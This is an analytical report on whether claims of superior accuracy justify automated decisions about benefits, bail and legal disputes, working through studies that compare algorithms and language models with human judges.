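# Epistemic authority and the justification of automated decisions by claims of superior judgment

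## The argument that a system should decide because it judges better

The superiority argument is that a system should make a decision because it judges more accurately than the people who would otherwise make it. For example, a benefits office might refuse a woman's claim and, when she asks why, tell her that its system is right more often than any caseworker. Public agencies, banks, schools and courts use automated systems to make decisions about people or to advise the officials who make them. Some systems apply rules that a programmer wrote, and others learn patterns from past cases. People use the same argument to defend both kinds, and to defend decisions about bail, credit, exam grades and legal disputes as well as benefits.

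The office's answer is hard for her to dispute because she has only her own claim to argue from, while the office has the results of thousands. But nothing in the answer concerns her income, health or rent, and the office would have given her the same answer if the system had made a mistake.

In this report's running example, the office's caseworkers decide 85% of claims correctly and its system decides 92% correctly. These figures are invented, and they favor the argument by assuming that every claim has a correct answer and that somebody has found out what it was. In 1,000 claims the caseworkers make 150 mistakes and the system makes 80, so switching to the system removes nearly half of the errors. Critics of the argument need to address that reduction. But the system's 80 mistakes may include some claims that a caseworker would have got right. If there are *c* such claims, then the system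 gets right 70 + *c* claims that a caseworker would have got wrong. From the totals alone, *c* could be anywhere between 0 and 80.

Written out in full, the office's answer has four steps:

1. The system is more accurate than the people who would otherwise decide.
2. Therefore people should believe the system over human judges of the same question.
3. Therefore the system, or whoever runs it, may decide.
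4. Therefore the office owes the person no further reasons and no appeal.

Premise 1 is about error rates, and the other three are about what to believe, who may decide, and what the office owes people afterwards. Someone can accept any of these premises and reject the next without contradiction, so each "therefore" needs its own support.

### What each step needs

Premise 1 is a claim of epistemic superiority, meaning that the system is more likely than someone else to reach true or correct answers on a given kind of question. Checking this claim requires knowing what a correct answer is. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argues that anyone who wants to improve judicial decisions with AI presupposes an ideal of good judging against which to measure the improvement. Smuha takes an ideal from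 the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's work on "poetic justice", and it includes certain human virtues as well as knowledge of the law. Scoring a system against past verdicts measures none of those virtues. Correctness is easier to define in a benefits office, because a regulation that sets an income limit also determines much of what counts as a correct decision.

The evidence for premise 1 varies a good deal by task. In peer review, King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI-generated reviews better on every measure they could construct than reviews by well-paid human experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. They also cite two comparisons with conflicting results. For 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors who did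 not know which reviews came from an AI rated the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria. These studies measured different things, so Smuha's difficulty applies here too.

The evidence on AI judges is less favourable. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”* reports that two academics in Ireland, one of them Oisin Suttle of Maynooth University, found that skilled advocates could persuade AI judges to reach a particular verdict. This is worrying, though advocates also sway human judges, and a hearing would be pointless if they never did. The finding counts against premise 1 only if bad arguments sway the system more than they would sway a person.

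Premise 2 treats accuracy as a reason for belief. An epistemic authority is a source that others have a special reason to believe because it is better placed than they are to judge a subject. A neighbour who has lived on the street for thirty years is an authority for a newcomer who wants to know which cellars flood. Expertise requires more, because an expert's competence must pass a high threshold that doesn't depend on who is listening. Someone with a year of Spanish can translate a menu for friends who have none, but isn't qualified to interpret at a trial. Similarly, the office's system could be an authority for its caseworkers without being an expert, if 85% is a poor score for this kind of work and 92% only a middling one.

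The system judges better than the caseworkers, but it may not be better placed than the claimant, who may know that the payslip on file belongs to somebody else with the same name. Its accuracy over all claims may also be higher than its accuracy on refusals, which matters more to a claimant who has been refused. Suppose that the system refuses 200 claims out of 1,000, and that 60 of its 80 mistakes are wrongful refusals. It then decides 92% of all claims correctly, but only 70% of its refusals are correct. Even where there is good reason to believe a system, it remains open whether its verdict should replace a person's own reasons, which philosophers call preemption, or be weighed alongside them.

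Premise 3 concerns power. Practical authority is the standing to settle what others must do or accept. Courts and agencies have it, and so do football referees. When a referee disallows a goal, the goal does not count, even if everyone watching the replay can see the mistake. Legitimacy is the moral right to make and enforce a decision, and someone can have practical authority without it. A referee who bribed the league for the job lacks legitimacy, even if every call is correct.

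Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that writers on automated decisions often mistake accuracy or expertise for legitimacy. They ask why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, may set someone's bail conditions. Joe might be better at predicting who will turn up for trial, but the decision would still be Smith's. The philosopher David Estlund is known for the general form of this objection, that being right does not give anyone authority over others.

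A defender of the benefits office can reply that the law already gives the office power to decide claims. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that existing legitimate powers need no second authorisation, but they think new relations of power do need one. Automation often creates such relations because outside firms make policy choices when they design the systems. They give the example of COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool for pretrial detention decisions in the United States, which they say in effect transferred some of the state's power to its maker, Northpointe. The words "or whoever runs it" in premise 3 matter because the party that gains power from a system's accuracy is a person, a firm or an agency, and may not be the one to which the law gave that power.

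Someone can accept premise 2 and go no further in the argument. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, thinks that AI reviews can do the job of human reviewers in improving papers, but that an accountable editor must still decide what to publish. King and Worthington report that the organisers of AAAI-26, an AI research conference, added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. This kind of arrangement treats the system's reviews as worth considering without letting it make any decisions.

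Premise 4 concerns what the affected person, the one the office's decision is about, may ask for afterwards. When a shop refuses a refund because the customer bought the kettle 40 days ago and the limit is 30, it gives a case reason, a fact about the particular case that counts for the decision. If the shop assistant instead says only that the manager is nearly always right about refunds, that is a track-record reason, the fact that the source of a decision is usually right, offered as a reason to accept it. The customer can check the date against her receipt, but she can do very little with the manager's record, even if it is excellent.

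Contestability means that an affected person can, in practice, challenge a decision and have it corrected if it is wrong. A parking fine is contestable if the notice includes a photograph of the car and an adjudicator can cancel the fine, but not if the driver's only option is a complaint form that nobody reads. Defenders of premise 4 can answer that appeals also do harm. If the office's caseworkers reheard every claim from scratch using the same papers, and their decisions were final, accuracy would drop from 92% back to 85%. That is a fair argument against this kind of appeal. But an appeal that brings in new facts, such as the right payslip, could raise accuracy above 92%, and an office that hears no appeals loses one way of checking whether the 92% still holds.

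### Strong, moderate and comparative forms

In its strong form, the argument rests on superior judgment alone, and lines 2 to 4 are supposed to follow from line 1 without further premises. A passage in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* comes close to this: society was at the mercy of economic forces it did not understand, the machines now understand them, and so the machines will deal with them. The strong form makes most sense to someone who thinks that the only thing that matters about a decision is whether it is correct. On that view, once we know who is correct most often, there is little else to ask about who has the right to decide. Even then, line 4 would be doubtful, because an appeal that catches errors leads to more correct decisions.

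The Asimov passage is the epigraph to *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025), a law article that makes a broader case. It recommends automated arbitration, in which a system replaces the human arbitrator in a private dispute, as predictable, efficient and very cheap. This is closer to the moderate form, in which superior judgment is one ground among several. A benefits office could likewise argue from accuracy together with speed, savings, a statute that permits automation and a working appeal. Such an argument is harder to refute because it can survive the loss of one ground, but it is also harder to make because each ground needs its own evidence. The office can test how much accuracy contributes by asking whether it would keep the system if the system scored only 85%, the same as the caseworkers. If it would, the savings are probably the real ground, and the office should defend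 the system on that basis.

The comparative form of the argument holds that human judges are also biased, inconsistent and opaque, so nobody should reject a system for faults that they share. Zoe McCallum made this argument in November 2026 in "I would rather be judged by a robot", a post on the media-law site Inforrm's Blog. Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, sums up the case in a commentary of the same title (Downes 2026). The summary says that an AI understands the law completely, that the time of day does not affect its judgments, that today's systems are far less prone to make things up, and that even a slight test will show that humans are far more biased. Downes adds that one could argue in the same way about academic and career evaluation.

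Downes does not accept the conclusion, and argues that being judged by a machine doesn't feel right because people can sense a great many variations behind someone's conduct, even when they cannot name them. Downes credits this ability to our 86 billion neurons and calls AIs "still toys in comparison". As it stands, this is a weak objection to premise 1, because the number of neurons doesn't show who reaches more correct answers. When King and Worthington compared answers in peer review, which also calls for nuance, the AI did better. A judge who relies on variations that nobody can name is also opaque in the way that defenders of the comparative form complain about. The feeling may still have a better basis than the one Downes gives it. Someone can believe every figure about a system's accuracy and still object to its having power over her, which is a doubt about premise 3.

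Woods (2022) observes in *Robophobia* that scholars worry a great deal about machines' bias against people but rarely about people's bias against machines, although that bias is bad for the people who have it. One of Woods's examples is the self-driving car, which it would be a mistake to reject too readily. The example is useful for thinking about accuracy and safety but less helpful on authority, because a passenger chooses to get into the car, while a benefits claimant does not choose who assesses her.

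Sir Geoffrey Vos, Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, accepts much of the comparative form of the argument but opposes any machine-made judicial decision to which the parties have not given free and fully informed consent. In his lecture *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026), he warns against "illogically holding AI to a different standard" when people already accept deficiencies and risks in human actors. He also believes that machine-made decisions will in time prove at least as reliable as human ones. People already accept some of these decisions at eBay, which decides 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention. Vos still requires consent for judicial decisions on the ground that people have a right to an independent and impartial decision by a human judge.

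So Vos expects premise 1 to come true and still denies that premise 3 follows from it. Consent supplies the missing justification in commercial cases, where Vos sees no reason in principle to stop competent parties from agreeing to an AI arbitrator. In December 2025 the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes up to a certain value, with a human arbitrator to review its draft awards. Consent does not justify automated decisions at the benefits office, because claimants cannot take their claims elsewhere.

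Vos is less sure that advising will stay separate from deciding, because a judge who is short of time and money and receives 1,000 machine recommendations will end up approving them. A benefits office could come to act on premise 3 in the same way, even though no one has argued for it and caseworkers still sign the letters.

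## Testing whether the system is more accurate when outcomes can be observed

Premise 1, that the system is more accurate than the people who would otherwise decide, is easiest to check where later events show who was right. For example, a released defendant returns for trial or doesn't, and a borrower repays or defaults. A researcher can collect the forecasts that people and a system made about the same cases and count how many of each came true.

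Psychologists have been making such counts for more than seventy years. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compares two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the clinical method as thinking the facts over informally, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or other fixed procedure produces the forecast. Both methods can use the same test scores, life history and interviewers' ratings, so the comparison is about which method combines facts better. People may still be the best at gathering those facts.

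Meehl had only a small number of studies, but most later ones reached the same result. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 136 studies. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, although the two methods were about equally accurate in roughly half of the studies. Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of studies favoured the clinician, in a passage that Pollock reproduces in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

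Other reviews found a smaller advantage for formulas, or none. The 67 studies of mental health practitioners in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) showed only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. In medicine, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that diagnostic rules are rarely superior to doctors' judgment. None of its comparisons showed a rule both missing fewer diagnoses than doctors and classifying more people as free of the disease.

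So there is good reason to expect a decent formula to match or beat unaided judgment, and anyone who doubts this for a whole field has to account for a lot of evidence. But an average over 136 studies is weak evidence about one product in one office. The medical results also point to a problem with the word "accurate", because two forecasters can make different kinds of mistake.

### What one accuracy figure leaves out

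Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, 200 of which are fraudulent. A clerk who flags none is right about 9,800 claims, an accuracy of 98%. The office then buys a system that catches 150 of the frauds and wrongly flags 490 honest claims.

| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 490 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,310 |

The system makes 540 mistakes, so its accuracy is 94.6%. The clerk, who has never caught anyone, is more accurate by that measure. Of the 640 claimants the system flags, 490 (77%) are innocent. A claimant who has received an accusing letter cares about this percentage, which she could not calculate from the system's accuracy alone.

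Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed fraud (a false negative) and a wrongly flagged claim (a false positive). Compared with flagging nothing, the system avoids 150 false negatives and adds 490 false positives. It is therefore an improvement only if missing a fraud is more than about 3.3 times as bad as flagging an honest claimant. That might be true if a flag leads to a phone call about a payslip, but it is much harder to believe if a flag stops the rent money. The office has to decide this ratio itself, because it can't be calculated from the number of errors.

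*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports that COMPAS, an American risk-scoring tool, was right 89% of the time when predicting arrests for violent crime among 1,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. But only 11% of the defendants were rearrested for a violent crime, so a forecaster who predicted no such rearrests would also have been right 89% of the time.

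Researchers often measure how well a tool ranks people instead. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the share of pairs, each made up of one person who reoffended and one who did not, in which the tool rated the reoffender as riskier. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, cites AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six tools that American courts use before trial. Even at the top of that range, the tool ranks more than a quarter of the pairs the wrong way round. A tool can also rank people well and still overstate everyone's risk, which is a failure of calibration. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10% of the people to whom it gives a 10% risk will reoffend. Very few validation studies report calibration.

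Somebody also has to choose the score at which people are jailed, because a ranking alone doesn't determine whom to jail. Lowering the cut-off means jailing more people who would have done no harm, while raising it means releasing more people who will do harm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of cut-off normative, and a vendor who builds one into the product makes that choice for the court.

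### Whom the system beat, and what each side knew

Whether a system is "better than people" depends on which people it is compared with. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared COMPAS, the tool at issue in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, with 400 people recruited online. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants, with details such as age, sex, current charge and earlier offences, and predicted who would commit another crime within two years. Participants averaged 62% accuracy, against 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also tested a simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It did nearly as well as COMPAS, which has 137 features. A court choosing between COMPAS and its judges could therefore also consider a formula simple enough to calculate by hand.

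People and COMPAS were similarly accurate, but they agreed on only 69.2% of the 1,000 defendants, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Every prediction was a yes or a no, so exactly one side was right about each of the other 308 defendants. Because their overall accuracy was so close, each side must have been right about roughly half of the 308. Replacing the people with COMPAS would therefore have corrected about 150 mistakes and introduced about 150 others, hardly changing the total.

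Defenders of risk scores replied quickly. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues reported that an algorithm predicted arrests better than individual people did, and about as well as the combined answers of 20 lay people. Four of the eight authors worked for the office that administers the US federal courts. The distinction between one person and twenty matters because pooling many guesses cancels out some individual errors, and a defendant at a bail hearing normally faces one judge.

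Lin and colleagues ran a more thorough test, with 645 participants and four sets of cases. When they copied Dressel and Farid's conditions, they got nearly the same result, 64% accuracy for people and 65% for COMPAS. In those conditions, participants learned after every guess whether they had been right, an unusually good way to learn that judges almost never have. Lin and colleagues then tested people with and without this feedback. In the violent-crime cases, people who got it reached 83% accuracy, but people who didn't reached only 60%, far below the 89% for COMPAS. The participants overestimated the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare rearrest was.

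Lin and colleagues also gave some participants descriptions with ten further facts about matters such as work, education and drinking. In one set of cases where 9% of people returned to prison, the half whom participants thought riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, hardly better than chance. The half that an existing risk checklist rated riskiest contained 74%, and the half that the researchers' own statistical model picked contained 80%. Unlike the model, the participants mostly did not use the extra facts.

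None of these participants was a judge, so the experiments cannot settle premise 1, which is about the people who would otherwise decide. Judges have training, but they may not use much of what they hear. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of bail decisions in which a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5% of the participating judges. Judges in a courtroom are also exposed to things that can mislead them, such as a defendant's manner or a lawyer's performance.

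Giving caseworkers and the system the same facts is the right way to find out which combines facts better. It can be the wrong test for an office deciding whether to replace its caseworkers, because in practice they and the system will have different information. For example, a caseworker can phone an employer about a payslip and learn something that a system limited to the file would miss. The office should compare the system with caseworkers who can make their usual inquiries.

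### Whether the system predicts what the decision is about

Courts want to know who will commit crimes, but their data usually record arrests or convictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that many crimes go unreported and that the gap between recorded and actual crime depends on police resources. If two men sell the same drugs and only one lives on a street that the police patrol every night, he is more likely to appear in the data as a reoffender. A system that has learned to predict arrests will do well in a test that counts arrests, even if it has partly learned which streets the police patrol. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of missed court dates, which depend less on the police.

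The benefits office could make the same mistake by training a system on "overpayments". Some overpayments result from fraud, but others happen because a claimant misread a form or the office typed in the wrong figure. A system that predicts overpayments accurately may still be poor at detecting fraud.

Some decisions also have aims that no forecast covers. A judge passing sentence considers what the offender deserves and what will deter others, as well as the risk of another crime. If the judge imprisons a low-risk offender for a terrible assault, a researcher who scores every sentence as a prediction will wrongly count that sentence as an error. Bail decisions are better suited to this test because the law limits judges much more closely to questions of risk.

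### When nobody learns what would have happened

In bail cases, however, the court can find out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), a researcher at Google DeepMind, writes in the commentary *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the very decision system that people want to improve.

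Jailed defendants might not have behaved like released ones with the same record, because judges can act on information that the data set lacks. Suppose that two men of 23 face the same charge and have the same number of convictions. The judge releases one, whose employer has come to court to vouch for him, and jails the other, who has threatened a witness in the corridor. The data set contains only their ages, charges and convictions, so the researcher treats the second man as being as safe as the first. If a system would have released both, the researcher counts the second man's release as safe, though it might have gone badly.

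In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of the guesswork about what jailed defendants would have done if released. The court they studied assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. Because assignment was close to random, the two groups should be about equally risky. An algorithm can then choose the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, and the researchers can compare the offences of the remaining 80 with those of the strict judge's 80. Both groups then have the same number of people in jail, and the comparison needs no guesses because all 90 were actually released and their behaviour is on record. Kleinberg and colleagues did have to guess about defendants whom even the most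 lenient judges jailed, and they tried a range of assumptions.

Their estimates are among the best evidence for premise 1. With the algorithm choosing, the court could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without any rise in crime. It could have reduced racial disparities at the same time. However, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, which summarises a 2017 version of the work, gives the 24.7% as the fall in failures to appear in court and puts the fall in other types of crime at 11.1%. That is still a large gain, but voters told that crime would fall by a quarter would probably not realise that the figure referred to missed court dates.

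The study also helps explain the judges' errors. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from all levels of risk, rather than just the next most dangerous people. Judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people with minor charges and jailed low-risk people with serious ones. Even a model that imitated the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their habits more consistently.

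Ashesh Rambachan later analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the results, at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes, and letting an algorithm make the decisions where these mistakes occurred gave better results than leaving every decision to judges. The results of replacing judges in every case were less clear and depended on how one weighed jail against crime. This supports a narrower claim than premise 1 as vendors usually put it, because the algorithm's advantage was clear only for some decisions. All of these results also come from simulations rather than from judges using the algorithm in court.

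### A randomized trial of a bail score

The strongest recent comparison in criminal justice, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2025), took place in court in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, judges there choose between cash bail, which requires the defendant to deposit money to go free, and release on a signature, which requires only a promise to return. The study tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score that uses a person's age and criminal history to rate the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation only in randomly selected cases.

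The trial also has missing outcomes, but random assignment lets the researchers measure the difference between two error rates without knowing either rate. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and an unknown number of them, *N*, would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. Random assignment makes *N* about the same in both groups. If judges without the score release 600 of these people, then *N* − 600 face cash bail needlessly. If judges with the score release 620, then *N* − 620 do. The score therefore spares 20 people needless cash bail, whatever *N* is. The records show the other kind of mistake, releasing someone who then offends.

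In the 1,891 cases analysed, seeing the score made no detectable difference to the judges' error rate. The judges did pay it some attention, since their decisions matched its recommendation in about 76% of the cases where they had seen it and about 70% of those where they had not. For premise 1, the more important comparison is between the judges and the score on its own.

The score alone did worse than the judges. In an earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024), among the cases in which judges had not seen the recommendation, they released the defendant in 195 where the score advised cash bail and set cash bail in 89 where the score advised release. Nobody knows how those 89 defendants would have behaved if released on a signature. In the worst case for the judges, all 89 would have stayed out of trouble. Even then, the score would have imposed more needless cash bail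 than the judges did if more than 89 of the 195 stayed out of trouble, which can be checked in the court's records. In the full analysis, which allows for chance, the score led to more needless cash bail for all three kinds of misconduct. For violent crime, its total error rate was also higher than the judges'.

How much this matters again depends on how bad each mistake is. For violent crime, the data favoured the judges if a needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent offence. Many people would put the ratio lower, and for them the trial is inconclusive. For missed court dates the threshold was 1.63, so the trial is also inconclusive for anyone who considers the two mistakes equally bad. The data did not favour the score alone at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100.

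A defender of risk scores can fairly object that the trial tested recommendations, which depend on a cut-off as well as the score. The formula that turns ratings into recommendations reflects how much risk the county will tolerate. If the formula is too strict, it could recommend cash bail too often even if the score ranks defendants well. The county could then keep the score and change the formula, but it would have to test the new one, because a more lenient formula would also fail to flag more people who go on to offend.

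Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the facts behind the score to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release and give a detailed reason for each decision. It too was harsher than the judges, and less accurate overall. Today's models are much stronger, so this result is a poor guide to what they would do, but it does show that a fluent explanation is not evidence of accuracy.

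These findings do not contradict those of Kleinberg and colleagues, who built a machine-learning model from a large set of cases in one court system and simulated its use. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a simple points score in a different county with different judges. They had only about 40% of the trial's cases, and in the 2024 version they describe the analysis as an illustration of their method, not the final result. A court that wants to buy a points score can't rely on the 24.7% figure, which comes from a different kind of system, and the Wisconsin result does not prove that a better system would fail.

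### Whether the result holds elsewhere and later

Even a careful test measures accuracy for one place and time, and the result can mislead people who use the system elsewhere. If the office with the fraud system sells it to another office, which also receives 10,000 claims but has 2,000 frauds among them, the system might still catch 75% of frauds and wrongly flag 5% of honest claims. It would then catch 1,500 frauds and flag 400 honest claimants, so only 21% of the people it flags would be innocent, compared with 77% at the first office. Its accuracy would fall from 94.6% to 91%, but it would be far more useful, because flagging nothing would be only 80% accurate at the second office.

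In reality the system would probably not work exactly as before. Among larger studies of tools used in sentencing, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUC values from 0.57, which is close to guessing, to 0.75. They conclude that the evidence is too weak to establish which tools predict best or how any tool would perform outside the setting of the original study. People's accuracy also changes from place to place. Lin and colleagues' participants were about as accurate as COMPAS where 48% of defendants were rearrested, but less accurate in all three sets of cases where reoffending was rarer. An unchanged system could therefore be more accurate than the staff in one office but only as accurate in another.

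The system can also become less accurate over time within a single office. Parliament may change the rules on savings, or people who commit fraud may learn which answers lead to a flag. The office may not notice, because using the system affects which mistakes it discovers. If investigators look only at flagged claims, they will find the 490 honest claimants but never see the 50 frauds the system did not flag. With ordinary benefit decisions the bias can run the other way, since people the office wrongly refuses may appeal, while people it wrongly pays have little reason to complain.

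The remedy is to investigate some unflagged claims at random, but this takes a large number of investigations. Of the 9,360 claims that the fraud system leaves alone, 50 are fraudulent, so 1,000 random investigations would find about five frauds. Finding two or nine instead could easily be due to chance, so the office would still not know whether its system had got better or worse.

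## Testing whether the system is better when the right answer is disputed

Some decisions can't be checked against later events. Suppose a benefits office pays less to people who live with a partner, and a claimant's former husband sleeps at her flat four nights a week, pays no rent and minds the children while she works. Two caseworkers can know all this and still disagree about whether she "lives with a partner". Judges regularly decide such questions, but before anyone can say that a system answers them more accurately than people do, someone has to choose the standard for a correct answer.

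Researchers mostly use one of four standards: past human decisions, the opinion of an expert panel, a stated rule, or consistency across similar cases. A system can do well by one of these and badly by another, so a vendor who claims that a product "judges better" should name the standard.

### What each standard measures

Past decisions are the easiest benchmark to collect. For a master's thesis, Fernandes trained GPT models to predict, from the text of a petition, whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. Such forecasts would help a lawyer decide whether to bring a case. But agreement with a court is an odd test of superior judgment, because a system gets a perfect score only if it repeats the court's mistakes.

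In the running example, the system corrects 70 + *c* of the caseworkers' mistakes and makes *c* mistakes that they avoided, so the two disagree about 70 + 2*c* of the 1,000 claims. Since *c* lies between 0 and 80, the system agrees with the caseworkers' record on between 77% and 93% of claims. A system that copied all their mistakes would agree on 100%, so a manager who used the record as the answer key would buy that system instead.

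An expert panel avoids this problem, because a system can score higher than any single member. Salinas (2026) had law professors compare pairs of short answers to 40 questions without knowing whether a colleague or a language model had written them. The professors chose the answer they would rather give a student, and tended to choose the models'. They marked 3.53% of the models' answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12.06% of the professors'. These results are strong evidence that the models' answers were good by law professors' standards. But a panel can't detect an error that all its members share, and it may prefer a polished answer to a sounder one that reads badly. These professors were also choosing what to tell a student, not who should win a case.

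Answers are much easier to mark when there is a stated rule. If the office's rule says that anyone who stays four nights a week is a partner, a caseworker who says the claimant has no partner has made a mistake. But the rule may fit its purpose badly, since it would also count a night nurse as a partner. Some legal rules are also too loose to mark against, such as one that tells the judge to weigh all the circumstances. Whoever writes the answer key has to weigh them first, so the test measures agreement with that person.

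A researcher can test consistency without an answer key by checking whether similar cases get similar results. In about 50,000 decisions on invented cases, Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found that three language models varied far less than lay people and legal professionals did. That would matter to a claimant whose result depends on which caseworker opens the file. But an office that refuses every claim is also perfectly consistent, so consistency alone doesn't show that decisions are good. Someone also has to decide which cases are similar. Two women whose former husbands stay four nights a week have similar cases if only the number of nights matters, but perhaps not if it also matters that one of the men stays as a carer.

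### A war crimes appeal

The best-known comparison of a language model with judges reuses an older experiment. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. The appeal depended on one easily understood point of law. The researchers varied whether the precedent supported the conviction, and they also varied the defendant. According to a summary in Bownds (2017), *Decision-making*, the two fictitious defendants differed in nationality, biography and attitude. One was easier to sympathise with, but none of these differences was relevant to the point of law.

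The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the conviction, but the rates at which they upheld it differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had expected the precedent to have more effect than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy points, but didn't mention the defendant's character.

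In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy had no effect, the reverse of the judges' results. Law students in the same experiment had behaved much like GPT-4o. According to Tech.co's *Study*, a trade-press report, the students followed precedent 85% of the time and GPT-4o did so over 90% of the time.

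Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, which Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, reports that GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

Posner and Saran write that the model followed the law more accurately than the judges did. This is doubtful as far as precedent goes, which Spamann and Klöhn call weak in this case. A judge may have good legal grounds for departing from a weak precedent, so ignoring it is poor evidence of a mistake. The defendant's effect on the judges' decisions is much better evidence of one. A defendant's attitude might matter to his sentence, but these judges were deciding whether to uphold a conviction. Both defendants had the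 same case on that question, and GPT-4o treated them more consistently.

The 31 judges were split across four versions of the file, so only about eight read each one. But *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) also found no effect of precedent among 299 judges from seven countries who decided a similar appeal.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

Posner and Saran's second paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), uses a case with a clearer right answer. The case comes from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024), an experiment with 61 federal judges. A car accident was connected with both Kansas and Nebraska, and the judge had to decide which state's law applied. The choice could affect how much the injured person received, because the law in some versions of the case seemed to cap the damages.

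In half the versions, the judge sat in a Wyoming court, which follows a clear rule and applies the law of the place where the accident happened. In the other half, the judge sat in South Dakota, which uses a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers also varied which state the accident happened in and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, making eight versions in all.

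Judges followed the law about 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and less than half the time under South Dakota's standard. This time sympathy made no detectable difference. By Posner and Saran's count, the judges reached the legally correct result in 52% of cases overall, and GPT-5 reached it in 100%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law in every version, but some other models did not.

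On its face this gap is far bigger than any in the bail studies, but the result is narrow because all of those correct answers concern the same accident. A draft of the judges' study had been public since 2021, so GPT-5 may have met a description of the case in training. The judges also had 50 minutes in a lab, which is not how they usually work. In Norton and Rapoport's *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge in Missouri, describes reading the briefs, doing her own research and talking the issues over with her law clerks. Clerks might well have caught some of the mistakes, but it is hard to believe they would have closed a gap of 48 points. Many cases that come before a benefits office also get less than 50 minutes of anyone's time.

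### Whether the judges made mistakes

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran leave open whether models that never depart from the law are better or worse judges than humans. They follow Klerman and Spamann in counting any departure from the law as an error, but add that some departures may be lawful, since a judge applying a loose standard such as South Dakota's may be using discretion that the standard gives.

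Their first paper goes further and says, in a passage that Norton and Rapoport quote, that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad results. The paper also argues that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided as the students did and hardly anyone thinks that students are better judges than professionals. Posner made the same point in an April 2026 lecture by asking the audience whether they would want law students to be judges, as University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports. Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*, from July 2026, misreports this conclusion, saying that Posner and Saran found GPT-4o to be a competent judge.

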